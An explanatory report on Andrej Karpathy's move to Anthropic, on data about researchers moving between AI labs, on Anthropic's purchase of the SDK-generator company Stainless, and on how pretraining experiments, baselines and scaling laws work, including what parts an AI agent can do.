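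Sceptics on Hacker News thought Anthropic had hired Karpathy for his fame. One predicted that he would spend his time posting about Claude so that software engineers would buy subscriptions. Another noted that Karpathy had 2.5 million followers on X and Anthropic had 1.3 million, and expected him to do mostly research but thought it naive to ignore the value of his voice. A third replied that Anthropic no longer needed anyone's name recognition and would not pay him as much as he could ask for unless it expected serious work from him.

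Some commenters also held Karpathy, as Tesla's director of AI, responsible for the company's years of promises that its cars would soon drive themselves using cameras alone. Others blamed Musk. Anonymous comments are weak evidence of anyone's motives, but the point about Karpathy's following is sound. Roytburg's lower figure of nearly 2 million is still well above the commenter's count for Anthropic. Anthropic gained publicity from hiring him, whether or not that was a reason for the hire.

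### Why "defection" is a loose description

Karpathy left OpenAI in February 2024, 27 months before Roytburg's headline that he "defects to Anthropic", and had founded his own company in the meantime. He also does not seem to have left OpenAI as a dissident. He publicly backed Sam Altman when the board dismissed him in November 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*.

OpenAI therefore lost someone who might have returned, not a current employee, so Karpathy's move is poor evidence about whether its current staff are leaving for Anthropic.

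### The people who did move

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A personal blog post, *How the company that created modern AI accidentally created its biggest competitors* (2025), counts eleven who left to establish it in early 2021, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The post attributes the split to Dario Amodei's view that safety should be central to OpenAI's mission, while the company was becoming more commercial. Anthropic has fewer than eleven official founders because some of those who left, like Joseph, joined as early employees.

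The next prominent cases came in 2024. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He resigned in May, said publicly that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic. Pasricha reported in *Where AI Employees Are Moving* that John Schulman left OpenAI in August to join Anthropic's technical staff. Schulman had left Anthropic by February 2025 and later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

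Durk Kingma, another founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in October 2024, but he had left OpenAI in 2018 and spent the years in between at Google. OODA Loop's *Why the OpenAI-to-Anthropic pipeline remains so strong* (2024) presents him as the latest proof of a pipeline between the companies, though he fits that pattern no better than Karpathy does.

Andrea Vallone and Clive Chan both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026. Vallone had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the team that researches how models should behave and had recently led work on how they should respond to users in emotional distress. She joined Anthropic's alignment team under Leike (The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*). In June, less than three weeks after Karpathy's announcement, Chan said he had started at Anthropic that week. He had been the second person OpenAI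 hired for its hardware team, which designs the company's own AI chips (智东西's *突发！OpenAI芯片元老加入Anthropic* (2026)).

Some reports overstate the movement from OpenAI to Anthropic. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, mentioned the July departure of a senior safety and policy executive alongside the earlier moves to Anthropic. A departure from OpenAI is part of that movement only if the person joins Anthropic, and many people who leave go elsewhere.

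### Where OpenAI's founders are now

News reports usually count eleven founders of OpenAI: the nine people its 2015 announcement named as staff and its co-chairs, Altman and Musk.

| Founder | Left OpenAI | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | still there | chief executive of OpenAI |
| Greg Brockman | still there | president of OpenAI |
| Wojciech Zaremba | still there in October 2024 | research scientist at OpenAI |
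| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab, after some months at Anthropic |
| Durk Kingma | 2018 | joined Anthropic in October 2024 |
| Andrej Karpathy | 2017, and again in 2024 | joined Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Elon Musk | 2018 | runs Tesla and SpaceX |
| Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Pamela Vagata | before July 2024 | unclear |

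*Only 4 of OpenAI’s 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024), published that July, implies the early date for the last three. The four founders still at the company then were Altman, Brockman, Zaremba and Schulman.

Three of the eleven have joined Anthropic, as many as are thought to remain at OpenAI. This is weak evidence of a strong pull from Anthropic, because only Schulman moved there directly from OpenAI, and he left Anthropic after about half a year.

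### Moves that do not fit

The clearest counterexample is Cat Wu, who was head of product for Claude Code, the coding agent Karpathy had praised. She left Anthropic on 30 October 2026, announced her departure on 3 November and said within days that she would lead product management for OpenAI's core products (Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026)). Wu wrote that she respected OpenAI for showing that scaling up models works, for reaching more than a billion people and for treating good products as part of its mission.

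Two of Cat Wu's colleagues left Claude Code shortly before she did. Anthony Morris, who created its desktop version, had his last day on 23 October, and the engineer Thariq Shihipar announced his departure the next day. Shihipar wanted to rest before starting something new. All three spoke well of Anthropic in their farewells, and none gave a specific reason for leaving, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*.

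Wu had also left once before, in July 2025, when she and Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, went to the coding startup Cursor. They came back two weeks later. People in this industry change jobs quickly and sometimes go back, so a single move in either direction is little evidence of a trend.

Anthropic has also recruited from outside OpenAI. Ross Nordeen, a founding member of Musk's company xAI, joined Anthropic's compute team in the same month as Karpathy, Observer reported. In June 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. Noam Shazeer, co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI within a day of Jumper's departure.

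OpenAI has had no trouble hiring. It grew from about 1,000 employees in 2023 to more than 4,000 by early 2026, and about a quarter of its recruits came from Google, according to *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. Its best-known recruits of the previous year included Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery delivery company Instacart, and Denise Dresser, who had run Slack.

Well-known researchers who left OpenAI in 2025 mostly went to Meta. Keenable's *OpenAI-to-Meta accounts for more than a third of identified frontier-lab moves* (2026), an automated scan of news reports, found 38 direct moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to 20 August 2026, 14 of them from OpenAI to Meta. It found only two researchers who moved to Anthropic from OpenAI in 2026, and three who moved there from DeepMind.

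A second scan, Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), covered eight more days and a fixed list of seven labs. It found 41 moves, 24 of them to Meta. Thirteen people joined Meta in June 2025, during Mark Zuckerberg's recruiting campaign for a new superintelligence lab. Both scans can miss moves that journalists didn't cover, so they mainly describe famous people. They also count only direct moves, which excludes Karpathy.

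### Measuring the flow

Larger datasets avoid the bias towards famous names. The most cited figure comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described this as "a one-sided talent war".

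SignalFire did not publish the number of people behind the ratio, so it shows which way more engineers are moving but not how many. Eighty engineers going one way and ten the other would give the same ratio as eight and one, but would matter much more to OpenAI.

It is also unclear whether SignalFire adjusted for the size of the companies. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, three would move to Anthropic for every one who moved to OpenAI. With those company sizes, a raw ratio of eight to one would mean that an OpenAI engineer was about 2.7 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer. This is still a real preference for Anthropic, but much weaker than the headline figure suggests. SignalFire itself wrote that some of the imbalance was to be expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup".

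SignalFire also measured retention, the share of employees still at a company two years after joining. It took its data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate profile. Anthropic's figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was small then, and many of its recruits had chosen it for its mission, so they may not resemble the thousands who came later.

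The 2026 edition of the report, SignalFire (2026), does not update the retention figures or the ratios between labs. It does note how much effort the frontier labs now put into competing for staff, with human resources and recruiting making up 9.2% of their employees, a higher share than at the large technology companies.

The best newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies and compared how many people each company hired with how many it lost. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) published some of Zeki's results in August. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* summarised a similar comparison that SignalFire made for engineers in 2025.

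| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff still there after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, later in 2025) | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (all of Google) | 2.07 |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired per leaver (Zeki, 2025) | 22 | 5.7 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 |

Anthropic comes first on all three measures, but its lead varies widely. Its figure is slightly higher than OpenAI's in SignalFire's count of hires and losses, and almost four times as high in Zeki's. SignalFire and Zeki define the jobs differently and use different sources. Zeki leaves out managers, executives and non-technical staff, so a product leader like Wu would probably not appear in its figures.

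A ratio of this kind also mixes two things, how fast a company grows and how well it keeps people. If r is the number of people hired for each one who leaves, and g is the year's growth as a share of the staff at the start, the share who leave is

leavers = g / (r − 1)

Zeki puts the average yearly growth in research and engineering staff at about 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. With the 2025 ratios, the formula gives about 7 leavers at Anthropic and 21 at OpenAI for every 100 people employed at the start of the year. These are rough estimates, because Zeki's growth rates appear to be averages over several years. If Anthropic had lost people at OpenAI's rate, its faster growth alone would have given it a ratio of about 8. The reported ratio was 22, so Anthropic seems to keep its technical staff better.

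Even this estimate may be too favorable to Anthropic. Few people quit in their first months, often because their shares have not yet vested (become theirs to keep). Anthropic has just doubled in size, so many of its employees are new, and more of them may leave in a year or two.

None of the newer data directly measures movement between OpenAI and Anthropic. Zeki's published results on where leavers go cover DeepMind. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. This is better evidence of a drift to Anthropic than anything available for OpenAI. The latest figure for OpenAI still seems to be the eight-to-one ratio from May 2025, which predates Meta's recruiting campaign, the spread of coding agents and Wu's departure.

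Anthropic attracts and keeps technical staff unusually well, and in early 2025 it was clearly hiring more people from OpenAI than it was losing to OpenAI. But there is no good evidence that most people who leave OpenAI go to Anthropic, or that OpenAI was still Anthropic's main source of recruits in 2026.

### Why people choose Anthropic

Disagreement over safety best explains the early moves. Anthropic's founders and Leike had a dispute with OpenAI's leadership, and Leike described his publicly. Kingma wrote that Anthropic's approach to AI development "resonates significantly with my own beliefs", but he did not criticise OpenAI.

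By 2026 the explanation fits fewer people. Chan praised OpenAI's chip team and doubted that a better one existed. He said Anthropic's values, talent and ambition impressed him, but that he was leaving because he could not shake the urge to climb a new mountain from the bottom. Vallone moved from one safety job to another, which may reflect a disagreement but does not show one.

Salary alone is unlikely to explain why people stay at Anthropic. TechRepublic reported that Dario Amodei refused to match the salaries Meta was offering in 2025, yet Anthropic had the highest retention. Equity is a better explanation. An engineer who joined in 2022 held shares that had multiplied in value by 2026, and so had a strong reason to stay until the listing.

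Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left Google partly for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet listed. This helps explain why people leave Google, whose stock already trades publicly, but it explains moves from OpenAI to Anthropic much less well, because both companies were preparing to list. Someone who made that move for the shares would have to believe that Anthropic's had further to rise.

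Wu's case doesn't fit this explanation well, since she left within weeks of the planned listing. Some observers suggested that former employees might be able to sell their shares sooner than those who stayed. Wu said this played no part in her decision (Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?*). TMTPost noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what it was paying her.

Every frontier researcher needs **compute**, and Karpathy had said he needed it for his own experiments. DeepMind has access to Google's vast supply of chips, yet its ratio of hires to leavers fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A lab without enough compute would surely struggle to recruit, but among labs with plenty of it, other factors seem to decide where researchers go.

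DeepMind's troubles suggest that freedom to do research is one reason researchers change labs. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, then suddenly had to build products for Google. DeepMind also tightened its publication rules in 2025, delaying some papers by six months. SignalFire, citing employees, says Anthropic gives researchers more autonomy. That autonomy probably doesn't extend to publishing, since Anthropic is also secretive about its pretraining methods.

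**Successful products** have a clearer effect, at least on engineers. According to TMTPost, Shihipar tried Claude Code in 2025 at a friend's urging and immediately wanted to work at Anthropic. Wu already worked there when she spent dozens of hours directing an early version of Claude Code to build a training environment, without writing any code. The experience persuaded her to join the team. SignalFire also suggested that Claude's popularity with developers might be helping Anthropic recruit, though it offered only informal evidence.

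Karpathy admired Claude Code before he joined Anthropic, so this explanation fits him better than the one about safety. But it does not imply that Anthropic will keep its advantage. Wu cited the reach of OpenAI's products as a reason for joining OpenAI, and the company's own coding agent, Codex, was growing quickly by then.

Personal connections probably matter as well, although no one has measured their effect. Adler and Pritzel followed Jumper, Vallone went to work for Leike, and Kingma said he was looking forward to working with former colleagues from OpenAI and Google. Karpathy's manager used to work at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so OpenAI employees have had friends at Anthropic from the beginning, and each new arrival gives former colleagues another contact there.

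## Why did Anthropic buy Stainless in the same week?

On 18 May 2026, the day before Karpathy announced his new job, Anthropic said it was buying Stainless, a New York company whose software helps programmers connect their programs to online services. Anthropic wanted the Stainless team to improve Claude's connections to other software. Anthropic did not mention training Claude, but some of the trade press soon treated the purchase and the hire as parts of one plan.

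Alex Rattray, a former Stripe engineer, founded Stainless in early 2022. The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz invested in it. Neither Anthropic nor Rattray disclosed the purchase price. The commonly cited figure of $300 million comes from The Information, which reported before the deal that the two sides were discussing "at least $300 million".

Anthropic (2026) explained the purchase by saying that AI was moving from models that answer to agents that act. "Agents are only as useful as what they can connect to," said Katelyn Lesse, Anthropic's head of platform engineering. Anthropic already knew the product well, having used it to generate all its official client libraries since the early days of the Claude API.

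In *Stainless is joining Anthropic*, Rattray (2026) wrote that AI had changed what developers need from their tools. He praised Anthropic's lead in connecting agents to complex services. His staff would join the team behind the Claude Platform, which outside developers use to build products on Claude.

### What Stainless makes

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. For example, a company that puts Claude into its own app sends users' questions to Anthropic's API and gets Claude's answers back. The company's programmers could write all the code for this themselves, including the code to identify the app to Anthropic, format the data, retry failed connections and interpret errors. A software development kit (SDK), also called a client library, provides that code, so the programmers can write one short command instead.

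Each programming language needs its own SDK, and all of them have to change whenever the API does. Stainless automated this work. A customer supplied an OpenAPI description, which lists every request the API accepts in a standard machine-readable format. The customer also kept a settings file, stainless.yml, for choices the description doesn't specify, such as command names.

Stainless used Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, as an example. Cloudflare calls a website's domain a "zone". In simplified form, the description of the request that adds one looks like this:

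```
/zones
  post: create a zone
    account id: text
    name: text
    type: text
```

The settings file gives the request a place and a name:

```
resources:
  zones:
    methods:
      create: post /zones
```

From these, the generator writes a command that a TypeScript programmer can call as follows:

```
client.zones.create({
  account: { id: "abc123" },
  name: "example.com",
  type: "full",
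});
```

The generator writes the equivalent command for Python, Go and the other languages. If Cloudflare later adds a field to the description, the generator adds it to every SDK. The SDKs also record what kind of data each field takes, so a code editor can flag a misspelled field before the program runs.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way for AI agents to use outside tools. A company that wants agents to use its service sets up an MCP server, a program that lists tools, describes each one, and specifies the inputs it needs. The agent's software gives this list to the language model. To use a tool, the model writes a request with the inputs filled in, the server calls the company's API, and the result goes back to the model.

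A tool for adding a Cloudflare zone needs the same inputs as the SDK command, so Stainless could generate MCP servers from the descriptions it already had. By March 2026 there were 10,000 public MCP servers, and programmers were downloading MCP's own SDKs 97 million times a month, according to Toloka AI figures that Buntz cites.

This method is awkward for large APIs. Cloudflare's has more than 1,000 endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests. If each endpoint had its own tool with a 200-token description, the full list would take up more than 200,000 tokens before the agent did anything. In March 2026 Stainless recommended a technique it called "SDK code mode", in which the model writes a short program that uses the SDK. Stainless reported state-of-the-art accuracy in its own tests. If the technique works as well as Stainless claims, good SDKs help both agents and human programmers,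 which would make Stainless more valuable to Anthropic.

### Who relied on it

Hundreds of companies used Stainless, including two of Anthropic's main competitors, OpenAI and Google. *Anthropic Weaponizes AI Infrastructure With $300 Million Acquisition of Startup Stainless* also lists Meta, Cloudflare and the AI video company Runway. Rattray estimated that about a quarter of the world's professional software developers had used an SDK or visited a documentation site made with Stainless.

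OpenAI had tried to make SDKs without Stainless. Stainless's *OpenAI makes artificial intelligence accessible to millions* describes how OpenAI built its Python SDK by hand, which took engineers it could not spare, and produced another SDK with a free generator. Customers complained about the generated SDK. In early May 2026, OpenAI still stated on its Python library's download page that it used Stainless to generate the library.

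Cloudflare had a similar history. It tried several other products, but its API was too large and complex for most of them, according to Stainless. Within months of switching to Stainless, it went from inconsistent, hand-maintained SDKs to automatically updated ones in three languages.

### The wind-down

Stainless ran its generator on its own servers, so customers could not run their own copy. On 18 May it stopped accepting new customers, projects and SDKs, and Rattray said it would wind down all its hosted products, including the generator.

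Stainless did not publicly say when the service would end for existing projects. Scalar, a competing vendor, still found no date when it last checked on 26 September (*The Stainless SDK generator wind-down*, 2026). APIMatic, another competitor, told customers that the platform would close on 1 September. APIMatic refers to Stainless's transition guide, while Scalar could not see the transition page that Stainless had set up for customers, so the 1 September date probably came from Stainless. However, APIMatic also had a commercial reason to give customers a deadline.

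The closure did not break existing software. Customers own the SDKs that Stainless generated for them and can change them as they like. But once the hosted service stops, a company that adds a feature to its API has to update each SDK some other way.

Moving to another generator can break existing programs. Any generator can use the OpenAPI description, but it does not contain the command names from stainless.yml. A different generator might produce `client.createZone` where Stainless had produced `client.zones.create`, and every program that used the old name would fail after an update. Scalar says its own generator avoids most of this by reading stainless.yml directly. A free program called stainful also reads the file, but only for Python.

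Customers can also maintain the code themselves. APIMatic estimates that this takes 0.5 to 1.5 senior engineers for a small API in one or two languages. It says Stainless's guide also suggests using coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code. APIMatic, which sells an alternative, warns that an agent may let the SDKs become inconsistent with each other and that an experienced engineer has to review each change.

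### What the customers did next

Google and Cloudflare both turned to open-source generators in September. On 17 September, Speakeasy, a long-standing competitor of Stainless, released its generator's code as part of a partnership with Google. Anyone can now run it, but the licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share their changes, and some companies will prefer to pay for a commercial licence.

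Cloudflare followed on the 28th with Forge, which generates SDKs, command-line tools and documentation from API descriptions, according to *Introducing Forge* (2026). Cloudflare's *Introducing cf* (2026), published the same day, calls Forge "our internal SDK generator", so the company had evidently built it for its own use first.

OpenAI was still publishing documentation for its Python library in August, but it does not seem to have said publicly what now generates the code.

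### Did the purchase harm competition?

*Anthropic Weaponizes AI Infrastructure With $300 Million Acquisition of Startup Stainless* argues that Anthropic bought something its fiercest rivals depended on and took it away from them. Buntz similarly writes that Anthropic gained control of a "bottleneck" in the supply of tools for agents. daily.dev's *Anthropic's $300M Stainless deal lands hardest on OpenAI and Google*, a summary of an article in The New Stack, describes the deal as part of a pattern in which AI companies increasingly compete by owning the software that developers use every day. Anthropic had also bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, and OpenAI had bought Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers.

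Rivals certainly lost some time and money because of the closure. Anthropic could have kept the service open for paying customers, and OpenAI had already found the work difficult to do alone. But "bottleneck" is too strong a word, because there were several other suppliers. A month before the deal, Speakeasy compared its product with Stainless and three other generators in a press release carried by TMCnet (2026). One of them, OpenAPI Generator, is free and supports more than 50 languages. Google and Cloudflare had open-source alternatives within about four months.

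Anthropic did not gain control of MCP either. Techzine's *Anthropic koopt Stainless om agents en tools steviger te verbinden* notes that OpenAI also supports the protocol and that the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, now manages it. Any company can write an MCP server without Stainless.

Agents may also make generators less important. Lane (2026) argues in *Agents Will Not Look For An SDK Generator* that an agent can read a service's documentation and write a small client for the few operations it needs. This approach would suit a single task better than it would suit a public SDK, which thousands of programs may depend on for years.

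The stronger concern is about the smaller customers, which are less able than Google or Cloudflare to build a replacement. The number of independent commercial suppliers was also already shrinking. The API company Postman had bought Fern, a Stainless competitor, in January 2026, and liblab, another competitor, had joined Postman two months earlier. WorkOS's *Stainless alternatives* (2026) reports that developers reacted to the closure by asking whether they should find a generator they could own.

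None of this proves that Anthropic meant to hurt its competitors, because it would have had good reason to close the service even if OpenAI had never used it. Rattray said the team was closing the service to concentrate on the Claude Platform, and supporting hundreds of outside customers would have taken up engineers whom Anthropic had just paid a lot to acquire.

### Did the purchase and the hire belong to one plan?

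Buntz calls Karpathy's hiring and the Stainless purchase a "two-front move", in which Karpathy's team improves the model and Stainless connects it to the outside world. He ties both to Software 3.0, Karpathy's term for programming in ordinary language. Both involve agents, but Buntz quotes nobody at Anthropic who links the two events.

Anthropic has not publicly linked its purchase of Stainless to Karpathy's hiring. Neither the company nor Rattray mentioned Karpathy or pretraining when they announced the purchase, and Karpathy and Joseph did not mention Stainless the next day.

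The timing is weak evidence too. The Information first reported the talks on a Tuesday evening, which must have been 12 May at the latest, so the purchase was under discussion at least six days before Anthropic announced it. It is not known when Karpathy's talks began. Anthropic was hiring and expanding quickly that spring, so two big announcements in one week could easily be a coincidence.

The two groups also do different work. Stainless's engineers joined the Claude Platform team, where they help outside developers use Claude and help Claude use other companies' services. Karpathy's group works on pretraining. An agent that runs pretraining experiments operates on Anthropic's own computers and does not need an SDK from Cloudflare or Google. It might use MCP to look up the results of earlier experiments, but Anthropic invented MCP and could have set that up without buying Stainless.

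Stainless's technology could be more useful in post-training. Anthropic could use it to generate many MCP servers, then use reinforcement learning on those servers to train Claude to work with unfamiliar tools. Anthropic has not said it plans to do this, and such training would fall outside the pretraining work that Joseph described.

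## What does pretraining research consist of, and which parts can Claude do?

Pretraining researchers look for changes that give a model a lower loss for the same compute, or the same loss for less compute. Claude can write the code for these changes, run the experiments and analyse the results. It is weaker at choosing which changes are worth testing, and it still has to wait for chips to run the experiments.

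Anthropic has not published the methods of Karpathy's team. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research from the inside in autumn 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could hand other developers "a roadmap". The best public guide to this kind of work is therefore research done elsewhere, mostly on small models.

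### What researchers can change

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimisers, and their setup shows most of the choices in a pretraining run. Their **data** came from three public collections: 3.8 trillion tokens of web text, 250 billion of code and 55 billion of mathematics. If these were sampled in proportion to their size, mathematics would make up just over 1% of the training data. A researcher who wants better reasoning can raise that share, but the model then trains on less of everything else. Someone also has to decide which web pages to discard as junk or duplicates.

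The **architecture** is the layout of the network, including the number of layers, their width, and the attention mechanism, which determines how the model uses information from earlier tokens. Wen and colleagues gave all their models 32 layers and varied the width to produce four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

The **optimiser**'s main setting is the learning rate, which was one hundredth in the micrograd example. A rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes compute. Researchers usually lower it towards the end of a run. AdamW, long the standard optimiser, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, a newer one, treats a layer's parameters as a table of numbers and adjusts the table as a whole.

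**Numerical precision** is the number of bits the chips use for each number. Using fewer bits speeds up arithmetic and saves memory, but rounding errors can spoil a long run. Wen and colleagues kept the parameters in 32 bits and the intermediate results in 16.

Finally, a large run needs **software** to divide the model and the text among thousands of chips, combine their results at every step, and restart from a saved copy when a chip fails. Engineers also write kernels, short programs that carry out one operation on a chip as efficiently as possible. Claude already helps with this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case in which an upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours.

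The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much such changes can add up. Entrants train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Entrants mostly changed the architecture at first, then worked on attention and on dividing the work among chips, and later on optimisers and kernels. Muon came out of this contest, and the developers of Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, later adopted a version of it.

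By METR's classification, most of the progress came from changes that took little or moderate insight. These made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas contributed a further factor of about 1.5, making it 31 times faster overall. This is encouraging for the use of agents, which are good at small, testable improvements.

### From an idea to a measured result

An experiment starts with an idea, such as replacing AdamW with Muon. Models can produce ideas quickly, but many of the ideas are bad. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) asked models to propose changes to small language models, had another model write the code, and trained the results from scratch. Of the changes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol proposed to ordinary next-token models, 52.5% made the loss worse. That fell to 29.6% when it could consult records of 300 earlier experiments. The paper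 did not test Claude.

People still have the clearest advantage in choosing among ideas, which needs no training chips. Ted Moskovitz leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, which studies how to turn compute into better models. In 2026, he told Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model line, had better research taste than any model before it but was still "not as good as your average researcher", or at least the average researcher at Anthropic. For each experiment, his team has to ask whether the answer would help make Claude smarter or would merely be interesting.

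Once someone has specified an experiment, Claude can usually write the code. Anthropic says Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. A person or another agent still has to check that the code tests the intended idea, because a program can run without errors and test something else. Station, an AI system that set one of the speedrun records, found that the compiled training code had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

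The next step is a small training run, which has to wait for chips. Lin and colleagues needed about 45 hours of chip time to train one model with 486 million parameters, or between five and six hours on eight chips. An agent can't shorten a run by writing code faster, but it can start several at once if chips are available, restart those that crash, and stop those that look hopeless. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports that its system, which lets an agent edit the training code of Karpathy's nanochat, made its search up to 2.4 times as efficient by stopping poor runs early.

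However, an agent that stops training runs early could discard the optimiser that would have performed better by the end. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse near the end of training, when the learning rate falls.

The researcher next compares the result with a baseline, a run of the unmodified recipe. Almost any change looks good next to a badly tuned baseline. Wen and colleagues took a recipe that many researchers had copied from GPT-3, tuned only its learning rate, and made training up to twice as fast. Researchers had claimed gains of that size for several new optimisers. Weak baselines also affect research on agents. *AlphaLab* (2026) reports that a system of agents achieved 22% lower loss in pretraining than its baseline, but the baseline was a single attempt by the same model. A human researcher would also expect to beat a first attempt after many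 experiments.

Chance is another difficulty, since two runs of the same code start from different random numbers and end with slightly different losses. The startup Prime Intellect had to deal with this in August 2026, when it let 18 models work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps and mostly involves changes to the optimiser. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* explains that an agent could claim a record only if its average loss over eight runs was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official 3.28. An agent would pass this test by luck alone about once in a thousand tries.

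Good agents handled the noise well, testing borderline changes on three runs and using eight only when the odds justified it. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured it for itself.

People still have to decide what counts as a fair comparison, and experts disagree. Wen and colleagues found that Muon and similar optimisers beat the improved versions of AdamW, while *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) puts two others, AdEMAMix and MARS, well ahead. Wen and colleagues think most of the discrepancy comes from batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between adjustments. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other group did its most careful tuning with 100,000 or fewer. An agent that copied either setup would have measured its gains correctly but could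 still have picked the wrong optimiser for a large run.

### Scaling laws and saved compute

If a change helps a small model, researchers repeat the experiment at several larger sizes and fit a scaling law to the results. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

L is the pretraining loss and C is the compute used for training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A is the gap between L and E at one unit of compute, and b sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, A and b from the small runs, then put in the compute of the planned large run to predict its loss.

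Suppose that E is 1.5, A is 1 and b is 0.1, with C in units of 10¹⁸ operations. These numbers are invented for convenience. A run with one unit of compute has a loss of 2.5. To halve the gap between the loss and the floor, from 1 to 0.5, a developer would need 2¹⁰ units, or about a thousand times as much compute.

The curve flattens as compute grows, so a drop in loss is a poor measure of how much a change is worth. With these numbers, 12% more compute lowers the loss by about 0.011 in the smallest run but by only 0.003 in a run a million times larger. Researchers therefore prefer to state a gain as saved compute, the extra compute the old recipe would need to reach the same loss.

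In the best-known result of Karpathy's autoresearch experiment, the changes his agent found cut a larger model's training time by 11%, according to Dr. Web's *Karpathy zu Anthropic* (2026). At that rate, a 100-hour job would take 89 hours, so each hour would do the work of about 1.12 old hours. Such a change would help Anthropic as much as having 12% more chips for that run. Gains also multiply if they don't interfere with each other, so two changes of this size would be equivalent to about 1.26 times the compute.

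A better kernel does the same operations in less time, while a better optimiser needs fewer operations to reach the same loss. Both free up chips, but only the better optimiser changes a plot of loss against operations.

### Gains that shrink or reverse at scale

A small experiment can give the wrong answer about a large run even if it is done correctly. Suppose a change lowers A in the example from 1 to 0.95 but also lowers b from 0.1 to 0.09. The loss starts lower but falls more slowly as compute grows.

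| Compute (operations) | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe | Compute the old recipe needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.500 | 2.450 | 1.67 times as much |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.294 | 2.272 | 1.33 times |
| 10²⁰ | 2.131 | 2.128 | 1.05 times |
| 10²² | 1.898 | 1.915 | 0.66 times |
| 10²⁴ | 1.751 | 1.774 | 0.42 times |

The change looks very good at the smallest size, but it has almost no effect at 10²⁰ operations, and at 10²⁴ the old recipe would reach the same loss with less than half the compute. A researcher who tested only the smallest model would adopt the change and waste more than half the compute in the big run. Testing at 10¹⁹ as well would show the advantage shrinking, which would make the researcher suspicious.

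Real gains can also shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as the best new optimisers to get the same result at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. The ranking of the new optimisers also depended on the amount of training text. Muon did best when the amount was modest for the model's size, but Kron and Soap did better with eight times as much.

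The largest of these runs took roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The hypothetical frontier model described earlier, with 200 billion parameters, would take about 17,000 times as many. Researchers have to predict across gaps like this, where a small error in b becomes a large error in the forecast.

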